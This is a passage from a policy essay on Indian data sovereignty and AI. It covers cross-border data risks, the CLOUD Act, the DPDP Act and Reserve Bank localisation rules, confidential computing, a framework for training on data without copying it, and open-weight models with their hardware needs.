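Infosys, TCS and Wipro have given Copilot to more than 300,000 employees, according to The Navhind Times. These companies build and run systems for Indian banks, insurers and government agencies, so their employees may put a bank's technical documents into an AI assistant even if the bank bans foreign AI on its own computers.

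An Indian AI agent would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, because the weakness comes from letting a model read untrusted text while it has access to secrets. A bank can reduce the damage by giving the agent read-only access to a few tables, blocking it from sending anything to outside addresses, and requiring a person to approve large searches.

### Four dangers in one phrase

People who warn about "data transfer" often treat several dangers as one. The consultancy EY's *Agentic AI report 2026* lists data leakage, covert surveillance and technology restrictions as risks of depending too much on foreign platforms. The last of these is the loss of access that India experienced in June. Krishnan added the risk of training on Indian data, and other writers worry about what an observer could work out from officials' questions. The dangers to data are therefore leakage, use in training,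 access by a foreign government and patterns visible across many requests.

Leakage means that the file reaches someone neither the bank nor the provider intended to see it. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. Such cases make leakage the best documented of the four dangers, but they are the weakest argument for choosing an Indian provider, because an Indian company can misconfigure a database too, and a small one may have fewer people to notice the mistake.

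When a provider uses text for training, it keeps the text on purpose, and the model sometimes memorises passages of it. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data, some with personal details, using about $200 worth of queries. But models mostly memorise text that appears many times, so they are unlikely to reproduce a single loan file among trillions of words word for word. Bordoloi (2025) warns in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?* that other users could gain insights from an uploaded government document. That is possible on a consumer account with training switched on, but much less likely than an ordinary leak.

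Training on Indian users' data also raises an economic worry, even when the data contains no secrets. Rishi Bal, who runs BharatGen, one of the developers in the government's model programme, argued in Business Today (2026) that affordable domestic models would let Indian startups innovate without exporting valuable data. On this view, millions of conversations in Tamil or Marathi improve a foreign product that Indians later pay for. Bal competes with the foreign products he was criticising, but developers do use consumer chats to improve their models. The worry applies mainly to consumer services, because the standard business terms rule out training unless the customer agrees.

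The fourth danger is that someone could infer secrets from a user's questions alone, even if the user never shares a confidential document. Bordoloi imagines a senior defence official who repeatedly asks a chatbot about the range of hypersonic missiles and how long they would take to reach a certain country. A foreign government that obtained only the questions could guess that India was working on such a missile and which country it might target. Indian reports call this "inference risk", using "inference" in the everyday sense of drawing a conclusion. Similarly, if officials at a financial regulator suddenly asked a hundred questions about one lender's bad loans, someone with access to the logs could bet against the lender's shares.

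Bordoloi's example is hypothetical, and neither he nor Pereira cites a case in which a government learned an Indian secret this way. The reasoning is still sound, because intelligence services have long drawn conclusions from who contacts whom and how often. Bordoloi suggests spreading questions across many models so that no single provider sees the whole pattern. This would limit what any one provider could infer, but it would also make an ordinary leak more likely, because more companies would hold pieces of the official's work.

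### Storage, processing and jurisdiction

A provider that promises to keep data in India may mean only that it stores the data there. Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) explains that an Indian company can keep its customer records in an Indian data centre and still use an AI service that processes each prompt on servers abroad. Each request then sends a copy of the data in the prompt out of the country.

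In-country inference closes that gap. By October 2026, Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many developers, provided it for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models. According to Business Standard, requests sent to Bedrock's India endpoint can move between Amazon's data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad but not outside India. Using two regions gives customers access to more computing power than one would. Customers have to choose the India option, because requests to a model available in India may otherwise leave the country.

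This is an improvement because the loan file crosses no border during processing. That makes it easier for a bank to satisfy its regulator, although India has no blanket rule requiring all personal data to stay in the country. Answers may also arrive sooner. Amazon has said that the developers of the models on Bedrock cannot see customers' prompts, which would leave one foreign company with access instead of two.

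Amazon, however, is an American company. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion piece first published in the Hindustan Times, points out that every query to Claude or ChatGPT goes to a company under US jurisdiction.

### What the CLOUD Act allows

The American law that Indian writers usually cite is the CLOUD Act of March 2018. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. US investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data held abroad. Under the Act, a provider must preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

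American investigators still need a legal basis for each demand. To get the contents of an Indian bank's loan file, they would normally have to show a judge probable cause to believe that it contains evidence of a crime. But a court can forbid the provider from telling the bank about a demand, so the bank might not know in time to object.

The provider can object too. The Act created a special procedure for when disclosure would break another country's law, but only if that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia had such agreements by the end of 2025, but India did not, so a provider holding Indian data would have to rely on older and less certain arguments about respect for foreign law.

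The Act can also apply to a foreign company that does enough business in the United States for American courts to have jurisdiction over it, which could include a large Indian IT firm with American offices. Pereira's proposal that the most sensitive work should run only on models and infrastructure under Indian jurisdiction would therefore need to add the condition that no other country's courts can give the operator orders.

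A defence ministry probably fears surveillance by foreign intelligence agencies more than criminal warrants. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed US agencies to require American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. An Indian official is more likely to be targeted under that power than in a criminal investigation. Chinese services pose a similar problem because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

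### The testimony in Paris

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The rapporteur asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data entrusted to Microsoft through the state's central purchasing body would never go to the US government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened.

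The Navhind Times reports only the first half of that answer. Carniaux was in effect describing the law, because no company can promise to disobey a valid order from its home country's courts. He also told the senators that Microsoft checks whether each request is well founded and resists those that are not. His statement that no such transfer had taken place is the company's own account, which an outsider could not easily check, particularly if some orders were secret.

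The testimony is good evidence that storing data in a European data centre does not put it beyond the reach of American law, and the same reasoning applies to a data centre in Mumbai. It is not evidence that the US government has been reading French files. A ministry preparing for trade talks with the United States has to take this risk seriously, though an Indian bank that mainly fears fraudsters can reasonably give it little weight.

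### What providers offer in reply

Providers have three main answers to these worries, besides moving inference to India.

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider processes the loan file without storing the text. This protects against leaks from old logs and prevents the provider from training on the text later. It also limits what a government can obtain, since an order for last month's prompts would produce little, but a government could still order the provider to start recording future prompts. Only approved customers get these agreements, and the terms usually allow exceptions for legal duties or suspected abuse. Customers also have to trust the provider or an auditor that the text is not kept, because they cannot check this from outside.

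Customer-held keys protect the data that the provider stores. The provider encrypts saved conversations and files with a key that the bank controls, perhaps on a device in its own building. If the bank withdraws the key, the stored copies become unreadable, even to a thief who has already taken them. If the US government demanded the data, a provider without the key could hand over only encrypted copies. But the model needs readable text, so the bank's system has to release the key or the decrypted file whenever the officer asks a question, and the provider's machines can read the data for those seconds. A bank that uses the service all day leaves the key available all day, which removes much of the protection against an insider or a government order aimed at live use.

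Confidential computing is the only one of the three that protects the file while the model is working on it. The processor encrypts the memory and isolates the running program, so that the data centre's own administrators cannot look inside. Before sending the file, the bank's software requests a signed fingerprint of the running program from the chip, a step called attestation. If the fingerprint does not match the approved program, the software sends nothing. If the provider added a hidden recorder on a government's orders, the fingerprint would change and the bank would notice.

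This works only if an independent party has examined the approved program, because a program that saves every prompt will also produce a valid fingerprint. Developers of proprietary models may be reluctant to allow such an inspection. The bank must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which for most large models is American. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server, such as the data centre's operator, could defeat these protections on recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack cannot be carried out over the internet.

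A bank that sends a loan file to a foreign model can avoid most of the practical risk with a business contract that requires zero retention and inference in India. Under that contract, the provider can't train on the file, there are few logs to steal, and the file stays in the country. The bank still has to restrict its AI agents and stop staff from using personal accounts, whichever country the model comes from.

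The missile researcher in Bordoloi's example is harder to protect. With zero retention, the provider would not store the text of the questions, and confidential computing could prevent it from reading them, but it would still know which organisation had sent requests, when, and how many. A ministry can hide which official asked a question by sending all its questions through one shared account, but it has to run the model on its own machines to hide the number of questions from an outside company.

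## What Indian law says about sending data abroad

Indian law allows companies to send most personal data abroad. From 13 May 2027, the country's general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act), will let the government restrict transfers to countries it names. As of December 2026, the strictest limits come from industry regulators, above all the Reserve Bank of India.

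### How the DPDP Act treats transfers

The Act places most duties on the "data fiduciary", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A "data processor" handles the data on a fiduciary's behalf. When a bank pays an AI company to summarise loan files, the bank is normally the fiduciary and the AI company is its processor.

Section 16(1) of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) says the central government may restrict transfers of personal data to any country or territory it names in a notification. A transfer is lawful unless the government has restricted the destination. In the European Union, by contrast, a company needs a legal basis for each transfer abroad, such as an official finding that the destination protects data adequately.

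The government has not used the power so far. *Cross-border data transfers and processing by the State* (updated September 2026), a guide from the compliance company MYND Integrated Solutions, notes that none of the November 2025 notifications restricted transfers to any country. A privacy lawyer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *DPDP Act Allows Free Overseas Transfer of Data* (2026) also said that the law names no country. The article argued that large technology companies should have to store data in India, which the Act does not require.

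A list of restricted countries would be a crude way to manage AI risk. The government could use it to restrict transfers to China while allowing them to the United States, but the same rule would cover a free chatbot account and a business contract with strict deletion terms if both sent data to the same country. Restricting transfers to the United States would also disrupt email, cloud storage and much of India's outsourcing industry, so the government is unlikely to do it over AI alone.

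Section 16(2) preserves any Indian law that is stricter about transfers, so the industry rules will still apply when the Act takes full effect.

### What is in force in December 2026

The government is bringing the Act and MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) into force in three stages.

| Provision | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 43A of the Information Technology Act, with rules of 2011 | Makes companies protect sensitive personal data and sets conditions for sending it abroad | In force until 13 May 2027 |
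| DPDP Act, sections 18 to 26 | Set up the Data Protection Board, which will investigate breaches and impose penalties | In force since 13 November 2025, but the Board had no members a year later |
| DPDP Act, section 6(9), and Rule 4 | Let companies register as "consent managers", which help people give and withdraw consent in one place | In force since 13 November 2026 |
| DPDP Act, section 16, and Rule 15 | Govern transfers abroad and access by foreign states | From 13 May 2027 |
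| DPDP Act, section 10, and Rule 13 | Place extra duties on "significant data fiduciaries", including possible localisation | From 13 May 2027 |
| Reserve Bank circular on payment data | Requires storage of payment data only in India | In force since October 2018 |

According to Bahl, Bagai and Sumi, in *India*, the Act will replace section 43A once its provisions are in force. Until then, a company may send sensitive data, such as health records or bank details, abroad only if the recipient protects it to the same level and either the person it concerns has consented or the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person. These conditions, which do not bind ministries, are stricter than section 16 in one respect, because they concern the recipient's safeguards and not only the country.

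MeitY has considered moving faster. Takshashila (2026) reported that the ministry met Meta, Google, Apple and others on 22 January 2026 and proposed bringing several provisions into force immediately, including Rule 15 on transfers and the exemptions in section 17(2). A law firm's note on Mondaq describes a related plan to start naming significant data fiduciaries early. The January proposal does not appear to have gone through. In September, Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* still gave 13 May 2027 as the date for the main rules. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes an order on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

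Enforcement is further behind. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board on 6 May. According to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026), a ministry official said that the ministry had not finalised the appointments by 14 November. The Board therefore had nobody to decide applications from consent managers when the ministry announced a new portal for submitting them that same day, as IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported.

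### What the 2025 Rules add

Rule 15 also allows data fiduciaries to transfer personal data abroad. They must meet any requirements the Indian government sets, by general or special order, on making the data available to a foreign state or to a person or body under that state's control.

Under Rule 15, the Indian government could order AI companies to notify it before giving Indians' chats to a foreign investigator. An American company that received a secret demand under the CLOUD Act would then have to break either the Indian order or the American one. The Indian order would give the company a legal argument for resisting the American demand, and give India a reason to penalise the company if it complied, but it could not cancel the demand.

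How far such an order could go is less certain. MYND Integrated Solutions reads the condition as covering only foreign states and those they control. The US government does not control OpenAI or Amazon in the ordinary sense, though US courts can compel them to hand over data. A broader reading would let India set conditions on any transfer that exposes data to that kind of court order. The Indian government will show which reading it prefers when it issues an order of its own.

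Rule 13(4) comes closest to data localisation, a legal duty to keep certain data in the country. It applies only to significant data fiduciaries, which are organisations the government selects under section 10 for reasons such as the volume and sensitivity of their data or the risk to national security. These organisations must keep personal data inside India if the government specifies it after a recommendation from a committee that includes MeitY officials. They must also keep the related "traffic data", the records of how the data moves, in the country.

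This would be stricter than a storage rule, because a bank under such a duty could not send a customer's restricted details to a foreign server even for the few seconds a model needs to answer. The bank could still use an American company's data centre in Mumbai, because Rule 13(4) concerns where the data goes, regardless of who owns the servers.

Rule 8(3) may also make some existing safeguards harder to use. It requires a data fiduciary to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, including data that a processor handles for it. One purpose is to let the Indian state obtain data for national security. In one official illustration, an online shop must keep a customer's order details for a year even if she deletes her account. In another, a company must ensure that its cloud provider keeps customer records and logs for a year.

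Zero-retention contracts with AI providers may conflict with this rule. A bank could argue that keeping its own copy is enough, since the second illustration describes a provider that hosts records, not one that reads a file and returns a summary. But the rule covers "any processing" by a processor, so a cautious bank will want MeitY to clarify it before May 2027. Requiring every AI provider to keep a year of prompts would also leave more data for hackers to steal or foreign courts to demand.

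Under Rule 23, the Indian government can also demand information from a data fiduciary and, where national security is at stake, forbid the fiduciary to tell the person concerned. Keeping data in India reduces exposure to foreign governments, but the Indian government can still demand access to it.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act covers only digital data about an identifiable individual. A missile design, a ministry's negotiating position and a company's source code are outside it unless they contain personal data. Section 16 therefore gives the government no power over many of the files whose loss would hurt the country most. Secrecy law, contracts and office instructions have to protect them.

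Section 3(c) excludes personal data from the Act if the person concerned has made it public, or if someone else has published it under a legal duty. If a woman in Kochi writes about her illness on an open blog, the Act does not require a foreign AI developer to get her consent before copying the post into its training data. The exclusion would not cover a post by her cousin sharing the same facts without her permission, but a developer collecting billions of pages would struggle to tell the two posts apart.

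The state has the widest exemptions. Under section 17(2)(a), the government can exempt agencies it names from the whole Act, including its limits on transfers, on grounds such as security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. Section 17(4) exempts all state bodies from the duty to erase data that is no longer needed. For five years after the Act's commencement, section 17(5) also lets the government exempt any data fiduciary from any provision for a stated period.

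Some exemptions from Section 16 help businesses. The section will not apply when a lender processes a defaulter's data to find out what the person owns and owes, or when an Indian outsourcing company processes foreigners' data for a foreign client. If the government restricted transfers to a particular country, an Indian bank could apparently still send its defaulters' financial details there.

### Stricter rules for money and government files

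On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India issued a circular, *Storage of Payment System Data*, which gave payment companies six months to start storing all their payment data only in India. The data includes the customer's name, the account numbers, the amount and the time. If one side of a payment is abroad, the company may also keep a copy there.

Even India's best-known localisation rule lets data leave the country briefly. The Reserve Bank explained in 2019 that a company could process a payment abroad if it deleted the data from the foreign systems and brought it back to India within one business day or 24 hours of processing, whichever came first.

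The Reserve Bank has enforced the rule against large companies. In 2021 it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new domestic customers because they had not complied. It lifted the last of these bans in August 2022. Going a year without new customers probably worried the card companies more than a fine would have. The Reserve Bank can also impose such a ban without waiting for the Data Protection Board.

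The Reserve Bank of India's digital lending rules, reissued in May 2025, also require lenders to store data on digital loans in India and, if they process it abroad, to have it deleted there within 24 hours. Since 2015, the insurance regulator has required insurers to hold records of Indian policies and claims in Indian data centres. In 2023, the securities regulator told the firms it supervises to store and process their cloud data in MeitY-approved data centres in India.

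Government departments buy cloud services from companies that MeitY has approved, and the ministry's guidelines require those services and their data to stay in India. Foreign-owned companies can qualify, as Amazon has. A department that wants to run a model on an approved cloud must still check that the approval covers the AI service and that requests do not go to another region.

An older law also limits what central government bodies can send abroad. The Public Records Act of 1993 forbids anyone to take public records, including computer files, out of India without the central government's approval. But it makes an exception for official purposes, and an official who uses a foreign chatbot to summarise a file could claim that exception.

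### A citizen, a bank and a ministry

From May 2027, section 3(b) of the DPDP Act will apply the Act to foreign companies that offer services to people in India, even if they have no office there. If a woman in India pastes her blood-test results into a foreign chatbot, for example, the developer will need her consent or another ground in the Act to process them. It must offer its consent notice in English and the 22 languages listed in the Constitution.

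She should also get more say over training. Under section 6(1), consent covers only the data necessary for a stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a medical app that asks to read users' phone contacts. Even if users agree, their consent does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to provide medical advice. A chatbot does not need to train on her blood test to explain it, so the developer would probably have to present training as a separate purpose that she could refuse. If she agreed and later withdrew her consent, the training already done would remain lawful.

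Section 16 may not help her, because it restricts transfers "by a Data Fiduciary" and she sends the data herself. If the government wanted to keep people off a particular foreign chatbot, it would have a stronger legal basis for blocking the service under the Information Technology Act, as it did with TikTok and other Chinese apps in 2020.

From May 2027, section 8 will make a bank that sends a loan file to a foreign model through an API responsible for what the AI company does with the file, whatever their contract says. The bank will also need a valid contract with the company and reasonable security. If the bank relies on the applicant's consent to process her data, section 11 will let her ask which companies have received it. *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* (Mohan, 2026) describes the Act as one of the toughest compliance tests the sector has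 faced.

The Reserve Bank's rules already affect this bank. If the file concerns a digital loan, a provider abroad that keeps prompts for the usual 30 days would break the 24-hour limit. The applicant's bank statements also list her payments, so a careful bank would assume the payment-data rule covers them. Running the model in India avoids both problems.

If a ministry uploaded a spreadsheet of pensioners to a foreign chatbot in December 2026 to look for duplicate claims, neither section 43A nor the main duties of the DPDP Act would apply. The pensioners could invoke the constitutional right to privacy that the Supreme Court recognised in 2017, but only by going to court. In practice, the main barriers are the ministry's own instructions and the cloud guidelines, and an official can get round both by using a personal account.

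From May 2027, section 7(b) will let the ministry process the pensioners' data to provide benefits without fresh consent. The ministry will have to use no more data than it needs and take reasonable security measures. Uploading every pensioner's name and bank account to a consumer chatbot would be hard to justify under either requirement. But the Act would not forbid the ministry from using a foreign model under a proper contract.

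### Which of the officials' worries the law covers

The law deals best with leaks of personal data, which do harm wherever the server is. The government's press office, PIB, puts the maximum penalty under the Act at ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion), for failing to take reasonable security measures. Breaking a transfer restriction under section 16 carries a maximum of ₹50 crore. Parliament thus treated careless handling as more serious than sending data to the wrong country.

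From May 2027 the consent rules will address Krishnan's worry about training on Indian data, but only for personal data. A ministry or company will still need a contract to keep its other files out of training. Rule 15 could limit access by foreign governments if India issues an order under it.

The law offers little protection against someone inferring secrets from the pattern of officials' questions. Rule 13(4) could keep traffic data in India, but only if it relates to restricted personal data held by a significant data fiduciary. The rule wouldn't cover a stream of questions about missiles that contained no personal data. Also, no data-protection law can force a foreign company to keep its models available to Indian users.

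Some of these gaps can be closed without a new AI law. The existing Act lets the government appoint the Board and decide which transfers to restrict. The government could protect its own non-personal files sooner, through binding instructions to departments and the terms of its contracts for AI services.

### Training a model without handing over the data

The DEPA handbook that Krishnan unveiled in October describes how a developer can learn from Indian data without receiving a copy of it. MeitY prepared it with the iSPIRT Foundation, a technology think tank, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). That article dates the launch to 30 October, while the news agency ANI dated it to 31 October. The government already has a related system, DEPA Inference, through which people consent to share their own financial records.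 The new framework covers large datasets with the names removed.

It has four technical parts: a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, a secure data environment and differential privacy. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to find tuberculosis in a hospital's chest scans. The developer and hospital find each other through the exchange and sign a contract, readable by software, that sets out the permitted purpose and privacy limits. The hospital puts its scans into the secure environment, an isolated set of computers from which the developer cannot copy files. The developer then sends in its model and training program. Webindia123 reported that Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, described this approach as "the model travels to the data". A well-built environment checks the program against the contract before letting it read the scans, and releases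 only the trained model.

According to the handbook, removing names would not be enough by itself, because someone could match a scan's date and the patient's age with other records. The trained model could also reveal something about a patient whose scan it had memorised. Differential privacy limits that risk during training. The usual method caps how much any one patient's scan can change the model's weights at each step, then adds random noise to the change.

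The privacy guarantee has an exact form. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's records, and let M be the training process. For every set S of possible trained models:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy limit. If ε is 0.1, including the patient's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an attacker who studies the model learns very little about her. If ε is 3, including her data can make a result up to about 20 times as likely, which is a much weaker guarantee. Practical systems usually add a second small number that allows a slight chance of exceeding the limit.

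A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, especially on rare diseases with few scans at the hospital. If a hospital agrees to "differential privacy" without agreeing on ε, it leaves open how strong the privacy protection will be and how much accuracy the model will lose.

The handbook, which Business Standard calls a draft framework, is not binding, so hospitals do not have to share data and developers do not have to use the system. A contract signed under it would bind the two parties, and the DPDP Act would still apply to any personal data. Section 17(2)(b) of the Act exempts processing for research and statistics if it does not lead to decisions about particular people, but whether training a commercial product counts as research is open to dispute.

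Sood said the framework could support cross-border work. It could help by letting a foreign developer train on Indian scans without taking them out of the country, though the developer might still take the trained model abroad. The framework does much less to reduce the risk Krishnan described, because that risk arises when people use a model. For example, a banker who wants a summary of an applicant's file has to give the model that file.

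### Whether trade commitments limit localisation

In February 2026 India and the United States issued a joint statement on a framework for an interim trade agreement. They promised to address "burdensome" barriers to digital trade and to work towards digital trade rules in a fuller agreement. The statement commits both countries to negotiate but does not require India to drop any localisation rule.

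The US Trade Representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers has repeatedly criticised the Reserve Bank's payment-data circular. American negotiators might ask India for terms like those in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which bars each country from requiring companies to use local data centres as a condition of doing business. For financial companies, the ban applies only if regulators have immediate and continuing access to data held abroad.

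A similar clause would put the Reserve Bank's rule at risk, because the central bank would have to accept access to foreign servers in place of storage in India. The clause could also restrict the government's use of section 16 against the United States and of Rule 13(4) against American companies. The government's own cloud rules would probably survive, since the North American agreement excludes government procurement and data held on a government's behalf from most of its digital trade chapter. India could still keep ministries' files on servers in the country, even if it could no longer require private companies to do the same.

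## What open-source models solve and what they leave unsolved

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers does not have to send its files to the developer, and no foreign government can switch the model off. But the ministry has to provide the hardware, maintain the system and accept a somewhat less capable model. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary one, and it came from a Chinese company.

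### The government's position

After the US curbs of June 2026, a senior MeitY official told the news agency PTI that India would rely on open-source models alongside Indian ones. According to Open Source For You's *India’s MeitY Bets On Open-Source AI To Defy Global Tech Restrictions*, the official rated foreign frontier models at "100 per cent capability" and called open-source and Indian models "60-70-80 per cent capable". The ministry considers that enough for a large share of office work, business use and software development. The official also said India must have its own AI that can find and patch weaknesses in existing software.

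In Outlook Business' interview *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, Krishnan said the IndiaAI Mission launched its model programme later than its other parts because of the early debate over whether to build Indian models or rely on open ones.

*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter by the finance ministry's economists in the Economic Survey 2025-26, makes the fullest official argument for open models. The economists object that users of a proprietary model cannot see its training data or know when the developer has changed its behaviour. They consider open models cheaper to start with, easier to adapt and less likely to tie a customer to one supplier. They also warn of uneven quality and scattered effort, and propose a government-hosted site where Indian developers would share code. To show that open models were nearing the frontier, they cite a report from November 2024, which is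 weak evidence of the gap two years later.

The October speeches added little on this subject. Krishnan implicitly favoured open models when he warned about proprietary ones, but Vaishnaw did not include open-source models among his subjects for the consultation paper.

The government's stance is therefore mostly a preference. The nearest thing to a funding rule is a promise about one project. In July 2025 the IndiaAI Mission confirmed that the large language model it was sponsoring would have an open-source licence (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Open Source AI in India*, the brief that reports this, recommends going further, with a minimum level of openness for all publicly funded AI and extra credit for open systems in government tenders. The Mission co-published the brief but has not made either proposal binding.

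A 2015 procurement policy makes open-source software the preferred option for India's central government systems, and bidders who leave it out have to explain why. *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mittal, 2026) traces the preference back three decades. But the policy is about access to source code, while a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, so the policy gives little guidance to a department buying a chatbot. The government doesn't insist on openness in its own AI services either. Its translation platform, Bhashini, combines open and proprietary models.

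The request that officials were considering in November could work against open models. An official told Business Standard that critical departments might have to completely avoid frontier models "developed by non-Indian companies". Taken literally, that would rule out a Chinese or American open-weight model on an isolated Indian server, even though nobody abroad could read its data or switch it off. If the aim is to protect data and keep services running, the request should distinguish where a model was developed from where it runs.

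### Definitions and licences

The strict definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. Under its October 2024 version, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, and the developer must describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release data it has no right to share.

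Few well-known models meet this definition. In August 2026 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about data. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture, Lambert (2026) counts Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight models. His examples of open-source models include OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Nemotron falls in between because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the training data. Lambert's test is stricter than the Initiative's because he expects the data itself.

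The licence is a separate matter, and it can restrict a user even when the weights are free to download.

| Model | What the developer released | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (Ai2, United States) | Weights, training data and code | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and copyright notices |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Weights and a technical paper | MIT | Keep the licence and copyright notices |
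| Sarvam 30B and 105B (India) | Weights | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and copyright notices |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, China) | Weights | Modified MIT | Very large commercial products must display the model's name |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, United States) | Weights | Meta's own | The largest companies need Meta's permission; Meta forbids some uses |

Llama's conditions would matter to the Indian defence ministry because Meta's policy forbids military use. Meta has made exceptions for the United States and some of its allies, but India was not on the lists it announced in 2024 and 2025. The Apache 2.0 licence has no such limit and is expressly irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. Licences can change between versions of a model, so a department has to check the licence for the exact version it downloads.

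A ministry needs only a model's weights, code to run them and a licence that covers the ministry's use to keep its files away from the developer, or to keep a service running after a foreign government orders it cut off. It also needs the training data and training code if it wants to find out what the model learned from, or to rebuild it without some of that material. An official who promises "open-source" AI may therefore be offering protection against a cut-off but little transparency.

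### Two ways to use DeepSeek

The Indian government restricted DeepSeek's own chatbot, which runs on servers in China, but Mittal reports that officials were concerned more about where the data went than about the model. In closed-door discussions, policymakers have treated the released model as a technical asset.

If a ministry official in Delhi asks DeepSeek's own service to summarise a tender, DeepSeek receives the text. If the ministry runs the same weights on its own server, DeepSeek does not even learn that anyone asked a question. The ministry can check this by disconnecting the server from the internet, because a properly installed model will keep answering.

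The same ministry could rent access from an Indian cloud company that runs the weights. DeepSeek would still receive nothing, but the cloud company could read the text, so the ministry would need the contract terms it would want from any provider.

Self-hosting can also leak data through the surrounding software. Some models come with extra programs that run when an engineer loads them, and an older file format for weights can hide executable code. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and their labels. The serving software may report usage statistics to its developers by default. A careful ministry would load only safe formats, read any extra code and block the server from making outside connections.

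### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights take up a predictable amount of memory:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with 100 billion weights at one byte each needs about 100 gigabytes (GB) to store them, plus working memory. Developers often publish weights at two bytes each. Engineers can round them to one byte or half a byte, which is called quantisation. This saves memory but reduces accuracy, usually slightly at one byte and more at half a byte.

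The table applies the formula to five open-weight models, the first two from Sarvam. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), gives the sizes of the Sarvam models and Trinity Large. The size of Kimi K3 comes from the investor Tunguz. The last column shows how many 80 GB GPUs are needed to hold the weights alone.

| Model | Weights | Memory at one byte | Memory at half a byte | Minimum GPUs at one byte |
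|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | 1 |
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 105 GB | 53 GB | 2 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 400 GB | 200 GB | 5 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 35 |

A standard AI server holds eight GPUs. A ministry could run either Sarvam model or Trinity Large on one such server, but Kimi K3 would need five servers with fast links between them. Newer chips reduce the number of servers needed. Eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, with 288 GB of memory each, have 2,304 GB in total, enough for Kimi K3 at half a byte per parameter.

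The largest models usually use only some of their weights for each token. Amazon Ergo, for instance, uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. This makes answers faster and cheaper to produce, but it doesn't much reduce the memory needed, because the server must keep all the weights ready in case the next token needs different ones.

Working memory depends on how much text people send and how many of them send it at once. While a model processes a file, it stores intermediate numbers for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For a standard design, the size of this store is:

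2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token takes up about 0.33 MB of memory. A forty-page file of 30,000 tokens needs almost 10 GB, and fifty officials summarising such files at once need about 490 GB, on top of the 140 GB for the weights. Newer designs need considerably less memory per token, but a ministry still has to plan for its busiest hour, because a server that works well in a demonstration with one user can fail when many officials use it at the start of a budget session.

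A ministry with modest hardware has to accept a weaker model. Mozilla used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare the best open models for each level of hardware. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best for a single GPU scored twenty-three points below. The Economic Survey 2025-26 recommends even smaller models for particular tasks, which would run on phones and personal computers. This is technically possible, since a model with three billion weights at half a byte each needs only 1.5 GB. Such a model could sort complaints by department, but it would be a poor choice for analysing a trade agreement.

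Organisations may find it harder to hire staff than to obtain servers. In a 2026 developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributes more to tooling than to the models' ability. In South Asia, 31% of respondents named a lack of specialised support as a problem, against 22% worldwide, and 39% named security, privacy or compliance, against 26%. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it had no reason to exaggerate these difficulties, but the South Asian sample was only 192 developers, not all of them Indian. The high figure for security suggests that running a model locally creates new security work for an organisation, even though it removes an existing risk.

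### How far open models trail

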